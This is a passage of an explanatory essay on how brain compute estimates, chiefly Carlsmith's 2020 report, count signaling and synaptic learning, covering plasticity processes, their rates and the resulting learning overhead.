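# Counting the compute cost of synaptic learning in brain estimates

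## What brain compute estimates count

A brain compute estimate is the amount of computing power thought to be enough to do what a human brain does. John von Neumann made one in 1958, and many have followed, some meant to forecast when computers might match people at mental work. The common method is to estimate how many signals cross the brain's connections each second and multiply that by the number of arithmetic operations needed to reproduce one signal. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and worked through this method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

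Carlsmith looked for an amount of compute that would be enough to match the human brain, and this may be well above the minimum. Counting the operations the brain uses can show how much is sufficient, but a more efficient design might need less.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which most estimators round to 1e11 (a 1 followed by eleven zeros). A neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long fiber called the axon that carries signals away. The voltage across its outer membrane is typically around −70 millivolts at rest. If incoming signals raise it to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to its many endings.

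Each ending meets another cell at a synapse. A spike that arrives there can release chemicals, which cross a thin gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, slightly raising or lowering its voltage. The strength of a synapse, also called its weight, is the expected size and direction of this voltage change, and it varies between synapses. The size is an expected value because release is random, and the probability that a spike releases chemicals ranges from less than a tenth at some synapses to more than nine tenths at others.

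Most estimates use the spike through synapse as their unit, meaning one spike arriving at one synapse. When a neuron with 1,000 outgoing synapses fires once, it produces 1,000 spikes through synapses.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Carlsmith gives about 1e14 FLOP/s for the V100, a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020, and about 4e17 FLOP/s for Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost around $1 billion.

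FLOP/s measures only arithmetic. A computer also has to store and move data, and in brain modeling this is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store all the synaptic weights, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts only the arithmetic and assumes that memory and communication are adequate.

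### Building the standard estimate

The calculation starts with the number of synapses, which textbooks put at an average of 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 1e14 to 1e15 in the whole brain. These figures are less certain than their frequent repetition suggests. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found the whole-brain range quoted with no citation or explanation. It found better evidence for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where counts from tissue samples give around 1.4e14, but it knew of no convincing figures for synaptic density elsewhere. On its blog, the publisher PLOS calls 1e14 synapses a "crude estimate". The low end of the range therefore has somewhat better support than the high end.

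The next factor is the firing rate. Neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but recordings in living animals suggest that they usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second. Carlsmith gives the most weight to energy limits. Spikes use a lot of energy, and Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough to sustain an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Using assumptions that all understated the energy needed for a spike, he got 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may also overstate typical firing rates, since experimenters tend to detect the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that they count as silent. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

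Multiplying the two ranges gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) thought this range too cautious and lowered its top to 1e14.

The last factor is the number of FLOPs per spike through a synapse. In the simplest model it is one, because the computer only adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is necessary, since a spike either arrives or does not. The addition does not need to be very precise. Standard FLOPs use 32 bits, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 would be enough.

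In a real synapse, the channels in the receiving neuron open and close over some milliseconds, so the signal's effect varies over time. Rahul Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate allows 40 FLOPs to reproduce this variation. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOPs as a high figure, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for complications nobody has estimated.

| | Synapses | Spikes per second | Spikes through synapses per second | FLOPs for each | FLOP/s |
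|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1e14 | 0.1 | 1e13 | 1 | 1e13 |
| An intermediate case | 1e14 | 1 | 1e14 | 10 | 1e15 |
| High | 1e15 | 1 | 1e15 | 100 | 1e17 |

The low and high rows are the ends of the standard range, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The intermediate row is one of many combinations that give 1e15 FLOP/s, though that total is roughly Carlsmith's median for the kind of brain model he considered most closely.

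A model must also compute when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulator may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, so this part can take as much compute as the synapses do. Izhikevich's simplified spiking model takes 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. The older Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the separate flows of charged atoms through the membrane, takes 120 FLOPs per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range for firing decisions is again 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He does not add it to the synaptic range because the estimates are too rough for a factor of two or three to matter.

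Older estimates are often higher, mostly because they use higher firing rates. In 1989 Ralph Merkle multiplied 1e15 synapses by 10 impulses per second, and in 1998 Nick Bostrom used 100 signals per second. These estimates share a method, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the method is right.

The standard estimate counts an operation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which matters a great deal once learning is included. Some simulators instead update every synapse at every time step, even if nothing has happened there. A commenter on Byrnes's post counted this way, taking 68 billion neurons (perhaps a slip for 86 billion), 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates per second, and got 6.8e16 operations per second. Counting only spikes, at one per neuron per second, would give 6.8e13.

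### What fixed strengths leave out

All the estimates so far assume that the brain's synapses never change. A model with fixed synapses might still perform skills that had already been learned, such as tying shoes. It might also retain a telephone number briefly, because continuing activity among fixed synapses may store some short-term memories, and the estimates already include the compute for that activity. But it could not reproduce the changes in synapses and neurons through which neuroscientists think brains form lasting memories and acquire skills.

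Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, which is called synaptic plasticity. Some of these changes last less than a second and others much longer. Neurons also become easier or harder to excite, and they grow new synapses and lose old ones. Carlsmith divides the brain's compute budget into ordinary signaling, learning, and everything else, such as slower chemical messengers and non-neuronal cells. He expects the last category to add little.

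The signaling cost is the number of operations needed to reproduce the brain's activity with all connection strengths held fixed. It includes the operations for determining when neurons fire as well as those for synapses. The learning cost is the number of extra operations needed to reproduce how connections and neurons change with experience. The learning overhead is the learning cost divided by the signaling cost.

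Suppose a brain has 1e14 spikes through synapses per second and each takes 1 FLOP to reproduce, ignoring firing decisions for simplicity. Signaling then takes 1e14 FLOP/s. If reproducing the changes in synaptic strength takes 2 more FLOPs per spike, learning takes 2e14 FLOP/s, twice as much as signaling, so the learning overhead is 2. The total is 3e14 FLOP/s, three times the compute for signaling alone.

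Some people use "overhead" for the multiplier on all the compute, which is easy to confuse with learning overhead, the extra compute divided by the compute without learning. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* (2019), Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, guesses "a factor of two" for going from a system that does not adapt to one that does, and mentions a method whose worst case is a factor of six. If these factors multiply all the compute, as Carlsmith interprets the factor of two, they are learning overheads of 1 and 5.

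The overhead also depends on the signaling compute it is measured against. Sarpeshkar allowed at least 10 FLOPs per spike for learning, on top of 1 for the synapse's basic multiplication and 40 for the shape of its response. Those 10 FLOPs are an overhead at the synapse of about 0.24 relative to the other 41, but an overhead of 10 relative to the simplest model, which uses a single addition. An estimator who borrows an overhead without the signaling compute it was calculated from can easily be wrong by a factor of forty.

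### Training and inference in artificial networks

Much of the argument about how much compute learning takes draws on machine learning, where engineers can count the operations directly. Each unit in an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The weights roughly correspond to synaptic strengths. Training adjusts the weights using examples, and inference runs the network afterwards with the weights fixed. The compute a brain uses for signaling is therefore the counterpart of inference, though a brain that learns as it goes is doing something closer to training and inference at once.

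However, training is usually measured in total FLOP and inference in FLOP/s or FLOP per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), as *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains. A brain estimate in FLOP/s therefore has to be multiplied by some number of seconds before it can be compared with a training total.

A learning overhead compares two amounts of compute over the same period of activity. ResNet-152, a network that classifies images, uses about 1e10 FLOP on one image and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. That ratio isn't a learning overhead, because it compares the many runs of the network during training with a single run.

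### Whether to add learning, and how much

Anyone starting from the standard estimate has to decide whether to include learning. Carlsmith includes it because learning new tasks is one of the things a brain does, but someone estimating the compute for a single well-practiced task might reasonably leave it out.

If an estimate includes learning, it must assign learning an amount of compute, and the possible values vary enormously. The table below shows why, for a brain with 1e14 synapses that each receive one spike per second. Signaling is assumed to take 1 FLOP per spike, or 1e14 FLOP/s in total. The learning figures are made up to show the arithmetic.

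| What the estimator charges for | Learning cost (FLOP/s) | Learning overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 FLOPs at each synapse once every 1,000 seconds | 1e12 | 0.01 |
| 2 FLOPs at each spike through synapse | 2e14 | 2 |
| 1 FLOP at each synapse every millisecond | 1e17 | 1,000 |

The number of FLOPs per operation hardly matters here, and the operation that takes the fewest produces the largest total. Nearly all of the spread comes from how often the estimator thinks the operation has to be done. If changes in strength are slow and rare, learning adds a negligible amount to the compute for signaling, a possibility that Carlsmith takes seriously. His best guess is that learning fits within 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse, the same allowance he makes for transmission. But he also points out that counting operations at every synapse each millisecond would give 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s across his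 range of synapse counts, for each FLOP per step. If neurons fire only 0.1 times per second, the signaling compute in the table falls tenfold while the per-millisecond compute stays the same, so the overhead in the last row becomes 10,000.

Modeling synaptic learning may require frequent computation even if synapses change slowly. A synapse whose strength changes once an hour may still depend on variables that change constantly between those shifts, and a model might have to keep updating them.

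## Deciding whether the estimate should include learning

Carlsmith's argument for including learning has three steps:

1. The estimate should cover every task the brain can perform.
2. Learning to perform new tasks, sometimes over long periods, is itself a task the brain can perform.
3. The estimate therefore has to budget for all forms of learning.

### Covering every task

The first step is to decide which abilities the estimate should cover. Carlsmith included learning because Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people do, including learning new jobs. Someone who only wants to run a translation program has no reason to include it.

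The estimate has to cover every task, but Carlsmith does not require a machine that has every human skill at once. If one person needs 1e14 FLOP/s to do physics and another needs 2e14 to write novels, the estimate has to reach 2e14, not the sum of 3e14. Learning still raises the total because it happens alongside signaling. A violin student's brain has to process the notes and change in response to them during the same lesson.

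The range of learnable tasks is also unclear. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards* (2019), Richards, who studies learning at McGill University, says researchers disagree about how sophisticated the brain's learning algorithms are. One reason is that they do not know how much human learning is general-purpose and how much is task-specific. If much of it is task-specific, a machine might match it with simpler methods.

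### Treating learning as a task

Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. His examples have time limits: an hour to solve a complex software problem, six hours for a mathematics competition, a week to review a scientific paper. Learning fits the definition if the time limit is long enough. The input could be thirty violin lessons followed by a request for a tune, and the output could be the tune.

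However, a system could meet this definition without changing any connection strengths. It could store recordings of all thirty lessons and consult them when someone asks for the tune, much as a language model can pick up a pattern from text in its prompt. The brain's ability to learn is therefore a good reason to require that a system learn, but a weaker reason to require that it do so by changing connection strengths.

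This weakens the step from "learning is a task" to "budget for all forms of learning". An estimate based on the brain has to allow for whatever the brain's learning processes contribute to behavior, and some of them may contribute very little. Richards told Open Philanthropy that the molecular machinery in a synapse could in principle involve many orders of magnitude more compute. But its main role might be to maintain and control a single synaptic weight, which is hard enough for a biological system. Experiments that disturb this machinery alter plasticity, but they would do so in either case. An estimator can therefore include all forms of learning in the budget and still assign almost no compute to some of them.

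If an estimate leaves out a process that matters, it will be too low, and a machine built to that estimate may fail at some tasks. Including a process that does not matter makes the estimate higher than necessary, but the machine will still be powerful enough. Carlsmith is looking for a sufficient amount of compute, so including too much is the safer mistake for him. It is not safer for someone who wants a best guess at the minimum, or who wants to know how soon a capable machine could exist.

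### The case for leaving learning out

Practiced skills require little new learning, and many other tasks end before slower kinds of learning can affect them. Carlsmith cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's observation that new neurons take more than a week to grow. An estimate for a six-hour mathematics competition can therefore ignore neurons that begin to grow during it.

There is also an engineering argument from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, that animals learn individually but one machine can copy what another has learned. He expected "big computers at the factory" to process large training sets and distill the results into programs for many robots with less powerful processors. The factory computers might have 1,000 times the power of a robot's computer. If the robot's computer ran at 1e14 operations per second, the factory's would run at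 1e17, but each robot would need only the smaller computer.

The factor of 1,000 compares the sizes of two machines. It is not a learning overhead, because the larger machine can serve any number of robots and take as long as its owners allow. Moravec's arrangement also works only while the robot's job stays close to what the factory trained it for. A robot that has to remember where its owner keeps the plates must either learn this itself or send its experience back to the factory.

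Leaving learning out of the estimate might also reduce the compute needed for signaling. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might need all its neurons and synapses only to help it converge on a solution while it is learning. If so, a brain that had finished learning might need fewer of them, and an estimate that multiplies the full number of synapses by their firing rate would include some compute needed only for learning, even if it treated every synapse as fixed. Nobody has measured how much of an adult brain, if any, would be unnecessary once learning stopped.

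### Snapshots and learners

Richards thinks it is reasonable to separate how much compute it takes to reproduce the behavior of a static snapshot of the brain from what it takes to make that system learn as the brain does. The snapshot has the knowledge and skills the brain had at one moment, with fixed connection strengths, while a learning system starts from the same state and changes with experience.

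Open Philanthropy recorded his best guess as about one FLOP per spike through synapse for the snapshot, or possibly a bit more. Learning would add an order of magnitude, though he says the figure could be higher or lower. At 1e14 spikes through synapses per second, the snapshot would take about 1e14 FLOP/s, and including learning would raise this to about 1e15.

On these numbers, including learning changes the estimate by a factor of ten. It matters much less on Sarpeshkar's numbers, which are 41 FLOPs per spike without learning and 51 with it. If learning adds only 1% to signaling, the decision hardly matters. At the other extreme, the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, gives a much higher estimate that he says would be a lot lower if it counted only inference. It can therefore be worth roughly estimating how much compute learning takes before debating whether to include it.

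A model of the fruit fly brain gives some idea of what a snapshot can do. Schons describes in *Building Brains on a Computer* how a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built the model in 2024 from a wiring diagram of all 140,000 of the fly's neurons. The researchers sent simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and let the activity spread through the network. The model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming, with firing patterns that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. It did not learn, fly or court. The researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, so the model's fixed connections do not fully explain its narrow range of behavior.

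Schons argues that any viable brain emulation must include the changes in neural wiring that result from activity, and says that no existing model has all the components he considers necessary. His requirement applies to reproducing a brain, which involves more than reproducing one of its skills.

People who agree to leave training out of an estimate can still disagree about whether to include learning. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain efficiency and AI, objected to Byrnes's estimate partly because, he argued, the brain has so many synapses in order to learn from little data. Byrnes replied that his estimate was for using a human-level system, not training one from scratch. But he had in mind a system that could invent new science as well as John von Neumann, and he considers figuring out unfamiliar tasks the main thing people still do better than AI. He also thinks such a system would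 have to keep updating its weights while in use.

Byrnes's estimate is therefore for a learner that has already been educated. It stays low because he assumes that learning needs little of the brain's activity, and he guesses that the kind of learning Cannell had in mind is relevant to less than 1% of spikes through synapses. If learning took 10 FLOPs at 1% of spikes, it would add an average of 0.1 FLOP per spike, or a tenth of the compute for a single addition. If it took 1,000 FLOPs instead, it would add 10 FLOPs per spike, or ten times the compute for a single addition. Even if learning is this infrequent, it adds little compute only if each learning event takes fairly few FLOPs.

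### Hard cases

#### Tying shoes

A snapshot of someone who can tie shoes should cope with a stiff lace or a loose knot, because ongoing activity in a fixed network can handle such adjustments. But if the same person has an arm in a cast and must work out how to tie a shoe with one hand, getting better at it over several days is learning. A snapshot would start from the beginning every time.

#### Holding a phone number for ten seconds

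Remembering a number for ten seconds may depend on changes in synapses. Carlsmith notes that short-term plasticity, which changes synapses for between some hundreds of milliseconds and a few seconds, is fast enough to matter here and may be involved in working memory, the brain's temporary store for information in use. If each change fades after two seconds, the brain would have to renew it several times to keep the number for ten. A snapshot might still be enough for this task if continuing activity among fixed synapses can hold the number.

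Many tasks, such as following a long sentence, depend on working memory, which may rely on short-term plasticity. A model with completely fixed synapses might therefore fail at tasks that seem to involve no learning. Because the estimate for signaling assumes fixed synaptic strengths, the compute for short-term plasticity falls under learning, even when the brain uses it only to perform a task. An estimate that leaves out lasting changes should usually still include short-term plasticity.

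#### A week in a new job

A new employee has to learn names, procedures and where things are. A snapshot of the employee's brain taken on Monday morning and unable to learn could do some of the work, but on Friday it would still need to be told where things are. It could keep written notes, as people with poor memories do, and that might be enough in some jobs. Notes would not help much in a job that requires new physical skills.

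A system that has to learn may not have to do so while it works. Suppose signaling takes 1e14 FLOP/s and the learning overhead is 2, meaning that learning takes twice as much compute as signaling. An eight-hour workday then requires about 2.9e18 FLOP for signaling and 5.8e18 FLOP for learning. Spread over the other 16 hours, the learning takes 1e14 FLOP/s, so the same machine could do both without being any faster. It would need enough memory to store a record of the day's activity, and it could not use what it learned until the next morning. With an overhead above 2, it would not finish learning before the next workday began.

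#### Childhood

As children learn to walk, talk and read, their brains grow and lose large numbers of connections. Moravec compares this to carving, in which neurons are trimmed from regular structures as the child acquires skills. A snapshot of an adult brain already contains the results, so anyone who can copy a trained system can leave childhood out of the estimate for running it.

If there is no adult brain to copy, the system has to start as a newborn and learn. The estimate then has to include the compute for every kind of learning that helps to produce the adult, added up over many years.

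#### Anterograde amnesia

People with anterograde amnesia form few new memories of facts and events but often remember much of their earlier lives. The best-known case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing much of both hippocampi, structures deep in the brain that help form such memories. Afterwards Molaison could converse fluently and repeat a short string of digits, but he soon forgot that a conversation had taken place.

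Molaison's case is good evidence that a person can hold a conversation without forming lasting memories of it. An estimate for holding a conversation could therefore leave out the compute for forming those memories. Estimates for most jobs would have to include it, and Molaison needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

He could still learn a motor skill, however, so he was not a snapshot. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, though he did not remember doing it before. Much of his brain could evidently still change, and the surgery gave no reason to think he had lost short-term plasticity. Nobody has observed a person whose synapses are all fixed, so nobody knows how well such a person could talk.

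The case also doesn't show how large the learning overhead is. The hippocampi are a small part of the brain, and removing them eliminated their signaling as well as their learning. The rest of the brain may have continued to use as much compute for learning as before.

### How earlier estimates treated learning

Most early estimates multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate and have no separate term for learning. Moravec used a different method, but it has no such term either. He started with the retina, which detects edges and motion, and estimated that a robot vision program would need 1e9 instructions per second to do the same work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 1e5 and got 1e14 instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls getting 1e13 from an earlier calculation based on the number of neurons.

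Scaling up by size includes the brain tissue that learns, but it assumes this tissue needs no more compute for its size than the retina needs to detect edges. Moravec said he was estimating the power necessary to match the brain's "general intellectual performance", which would normally include learning. His plan to train robots at a factory explains how they could acquire skills without doing the learning themselves, but he did not use the brain to estimate how much compute the factory would need.

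Carlsmith describes several estimates by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 1e14 connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2e16. In 2005 he gave an upper bound of 1e19 calculations per second for simulating a person at the level of personality, allowing 1,000 calculations per signal to cover complex interactions in the dendrites. Neither calculation counts learning separately, but the upper bound is large enough to include it, since it would allow 100 calculations per millisecond at each of 1e14 synapses.

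Sandberg and Bostrom made learning a condition of success. Their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, is about whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure and activity into a computer. They set out a series of goals for this:

- A functional emulation produces a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as a sleeping or waking state. They do not require it to learn.
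- A species-generic emulation produces the full range of typical human behavior and has full learning capacity.
- An individual emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other, and retains most of its memories and skills.

The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap treats the level of detail in the simulation separately from these goals. Most participants in an informal workshop poll thought that emulation would need something between a spiking neural network, which includes changing synaptic states, and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside cells. One participant, John Fiala, thought the chemical level or a more detailed one would probably be necessary to capture processes such as adaptation in proteins. Carlsmith gives the roadmap's compute figures as 1e18 FLOP/s for the spiking network and 1e25 FLOP/s for the chemical model, a difference of a factor of ten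 million. Requiring the simulation to learn does not by itself determine which figure to use.

Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate is the only one of these that includes an explicit figure for the compute used in learning. It uses 2.4e14 synapses and an average of 5 spikes per second, or 1.2e15 spikes through synapses per second. Learning takes at least 10 FLOPs for each of these spikes, which comes to 1.2e16 FLOP/s, about a fifth of the total.

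The table compares these estimates with Carlsmith's own. The entries for Kurzweil and Sarpeshkar follow his descriptions of their work.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Treatment of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 1e14 | No separate item; larger computers do the training |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2e16 | No separate item |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1e19 (upper bound) | No separate item, but a large allowance for dendrites |
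| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 1e18 to 1e25 | Required for a species-generic emulation, but not for a functional one |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 6e16 (lower bound) | At least 10 FLOPs per spike through synapse |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 1e13 to 1e17 | Included, within 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse |

Differences over learning explain little of the spread in the estimates. Without learning, Sarpeshkar's total would fall only from about 6e16 to 5e16 FLOP/s, which is still hundreds of times Moravec's figure. The estimates differ mainly in how often they count an operation at each synapse and how much biological detail they include. Whether an estimate already includes learning still matters when using it as the compute for signaling, because adding a learning overhead to Sarpeshkar's total would count some of the same computation twice.

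### Matching the count to the purpose

The table below lists what to count for several purposes. The examples use 1e14 spikes through synapses per second, with 1 FLOP each for signaling and 10 for learning, in line with Richards's guess. They also use a made-up figure of 2 of those 10 FLOPs for short-term plasticity, to show the effect of keeping only that part of learning.

| Purpose of the estimate | What to count | Example |
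|---|---|---|
| Perform one practiced skill | Signaling, and short-term plasticity if the skill depends on it | 1e14 to 3e14 FLOP/s |
| Run copies of a system trained elsewhere, with no further learning | Signaling and short-term plasticity; the training has its own budget | 3e14 FLOP/s |
| Hold a conversation and then forget it | Signaling, short-term plasticity and any other changes that affect the conversation while it lasts | 3e14 to 1.1e15 FLOP/s |
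| Do a job and get better at it | Signaling and every kind of learning that takes effect during the job | Up to 1.1e15 FLOP/s, or less if some learning can wait until after work |
| Perform any task the brain can | Signaling and all forms of learning | 1.1e15 FLOP/s |
| Emulate a particular person over many years | Signaling and all forms of learning, starting from that person's memories and skills | 1.1e15 FLOP/s, if this level of detail is enough |
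| Raise a system from a newborn state | Signaling and all forms of learning for the whole period | 1.1e15 FLOP/s multiplied by the number of seconds |

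## Listing the learning processes and how often each occurs

An estimate that includes learning has to cover several biological processes, some of which alter a synapse within milliseconds while others take weeks. The compute for each process is the number of times it happens per second multiplied by the operations needed to reproduce it once, so an estimator needs a list of processes and a rate for each. Carlsmith provides a list, but neuroscientists have measured few of the rates.

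### What changes when a brain learns

Short-term plasticity lasts seconds at most. For instance, a burst of spikes can use up the neurotransmitter ready for release, which weakens the effect of the next few spikes. Because each spike can change the synapse's strength for the next one, this process may occur as often as spikes cross synapses.

Long-term plasticity strengthens or weakens a synapse for longer than short-term plasticity does. The receiving neuron may add or remove receptors, the proteins that respond to the chemicals the sending neuron releases.

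Intrinsic plasticity changes the neuron itself, making it easier or harder to excite by altering the ion channels in its membrane. The review *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* notes that neurons generally become more excitable when their synapses strengthen and less excitable when those synapses weaken. The brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so one adjustment per neuron adds little to the compute estimate, even if it is frequent. However, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might be tuning its ion channels, and it has many more ion channels than synapses. If learning adjusts each channel separately, the estimate could be much higher.

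Metaplasticity changes the rule that governs plasticity. In one family of models, a neuron that has recently been very active needs stronger stimulation before its synapses will strengthen. Jedlicka, Benuskova and Abraham (2015), in *A Voltage-Based STDP Rule Combined with Fast BCM-Like Metaplasticity*, used a fast version of this to explain recordings from freely moving rats, in which strong stimulation of one input pathway strengthened it and weakened another, unstimulated pathway. A simulator can reproduce this kind of metaplasticity by keeping a running average of each neuron's activity. If neurons fire once per second, updating the average at each spike takes 1e11 updates per second. Updating it every millisecond takes 1e14, as many as the additions in the simplest model of signaling.

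Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, small bumps on the dendrites that researchers can watch through a microscope for months in a living mouse. The adult human brain may also grow new neurons, probably hundreds per day or fewer.

Finally, active neurons switch on genes and make new proteins. Biologists call this rapid when it takes minutes. Much of this activity helps produce the other changes, so a model that sets a synapse's strength directly may not need to reproduce it. Counting both the change in strength and the gene activity behind it may count the same learning twice.

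The table gives rates for a brain with 1e11 neurons and 1e14 synapses that each receive one spike per second. Where nobody has measured a rate, the entry uses an assumed rate to show the scale.

| Process | Timescale | Events per second |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term plasticity | Hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds | Up to 1e14, or one per spike through synapse |
| Long-term strengthening and weakening | Minutes or longer | 3e10, assuming each synapse changes once an hour |
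| Changes in excitability | Minutes or longer | 3e7, assuming each neuron changes once an hour |
| Metaplasticity | Depends on how far back the rule looks | 1e11, assuming an update each time a neuron fires |
| Growth and loss of synapses | Days to months | 3e6, based on adult mice |
| Growth of new neurons | More than a week | About 0.01 or fewer |
| Gene expression | Minutes or longer | 1e8, assuming each neuron switches on genes every 15 minutes |

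### Why rare changes add little

If a process is rare enough, it adds little to the estimate even when each event is very complicated. Carlsmith applies this timescale argument to the growth and loss of synapses. He cites a 2005 study in which Yi Zuo and colleagues found that 3% to 5% of the spines in several regions of the adult mouse cortex disappeared and formed over two weeks. Applying the middle of that range to a human brain gives the following:

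1. If 4% of 1e14 synapses turn over, that is 4e12 synapses.
2. Two weeks is about 1.2e6 seconds, so about 3e6 synapses turn over each second.
3. At a million FLOPs each, this takes about 3e12 FLOP/s.

At a million FLOPs per replacement, replacements would add about 3% to the compute needed for signaling, if signaling takes 1e14 FLOP/s. Each replacement would have to take about 30 million FLOPs to match signaling, and Carlsmith sees no strong reason to expect the number to be very large. If neurons fire only 0.1 times per second, signaling would take 1e13 FLOP/s, and replacements at a million FLOPs each would add about a third.

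The 4% figure comes from one kind of synapse in adult mice, and turnover varies between cortical layers and falls with age. *Pyramidal Neurons in Different Cortical Layers Exhibit Distinct Dynamics and Plasticity* (Tjia, Yu and colleagues, 2017) found significantly more turnover in the upper layers of the mouse cortex than in a deeper one. *Myelin Maintenance and Addition Regulate Synaptic Plasticity in the Adult Mouse Cortex* cites earlier imaging in which the share of stable spines rose from about 35% in mice 25 days old to 73% at 225 days. But even if a brain replaced all 1e14 synapses every two weeks, it would replace about 8e7 per second. At a million FLOPs each, this would take 8e13 FLOP/s, still slightly less than signaling.

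If turnover were much faster, replacing synapses could take more compute than signaling. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that networks of neurons can rewire themselves over tens of minutes. If 4% of synapses turned over every half hour, about 2e9 would be replaced per second. At a million FLOPs per replacement, that would take 2e15 FLOP/s, or twenty times the compute for signaling. At 1,000 FLOPs each, replacements would add only 2% to the signaling compute. Zuo's measurements suggest that lasting turnover in the adult mouse cortex is much slower than this.

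Carlsmith thinks the argument may also apply to many changes in the strength of existing synapses. Building receptors and channels seems to take a lot of resources, which should limit how often neurons do it. Some lasting changes need an unusual trigger. In their 1973 experiments on long-lasting strengthening, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo stimulated the inputs for several seconds at a time. A synapse that stores a memory for years also presumably cannot keep changing. Carlsmith finds these reasons suggestive but not conclusive.

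### When a rare change needs frequent computation

The timescale argument applies to changes in synaptic strength, but not to the calculations that determine whether a synapse should change. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone accepts that slow changes need little compute per millisecond, even if the learning behind them is complex. He thinks extra compute is more likely to come from the calculations a synapse must do at each spike.

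His example is a set of "flag" variables that mark a synapse for possible change. A synapse might strengthen only if the neurons on both sides of it were active and dopamine, a chemical linked to reward, was present within about three seconds. Because the dopamine may come after the neurons fire, the synapse needs a record that they fired, which neuroscientists call a flag or an eligibility trace. Most flags fade without effect, but a simulator may have to compute them all.

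Using compute on a flag at each spike can reverse the result of the timescale argument. If each of 1e14 synapses changes once an hour and each change takes 10 FLOPs, the changes take about 3e11 FLOP/s, for a learning overhead of 0.003. If the simulator also uses 2 FLOPs on a flag at each spike, the flags take 2e14 FLOP/s and the overhead rises to about 2.

There is some evidence that even the loss of a synapse depends on earlier activity in this way. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, imaged spines in the frontal cortex of mice over several days as the animals learned a fear and then unlearned it. According to their statistical model, calcium signals in active spines during learning protected those spines from elimination, but made neighboring spines more likely to disappear after the memory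 had consolidated. Spines rarely disappear, but predicting which ones will may require a record of activity from days before.

The objection shows that learning could need compute at every spike, but some learning rules allow shortcuts. If a flag depends only on when the sending neuron fired, all of that neuron's outgoing synapses can share one record, and a brain model would need 1e11 records instead of 1e14. A simulator could also store recent spike times and work out the flags only when the dopamine arrives. Both shortcuts are less simple if the flag depends on conditions that differ between synapses.

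Slow processes could also add up if there are enough of them. Marblestone mentions neuropeptides, signaling molecules that act slowly but come in very many types. For example, 100 slow variables at each of 1e14 synapses would take 1e16 FLOP/s if each variable needed one FLOP per second. But some neuropeptides, perhaps most, act on whole groups of cells, so a model might not need separate values for every synapse. Marblestone also told Open Philanthropy that he would find it very strange if a spike through a synapse required thousands of FLOPs, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random.

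### Which rules operate in living brains

How often a simulator has to compute learning updates depends on what causes synapses to change. The best-known rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. If a single pair of spikes were enough to change a synapse, synapses could be changing almost constantly.

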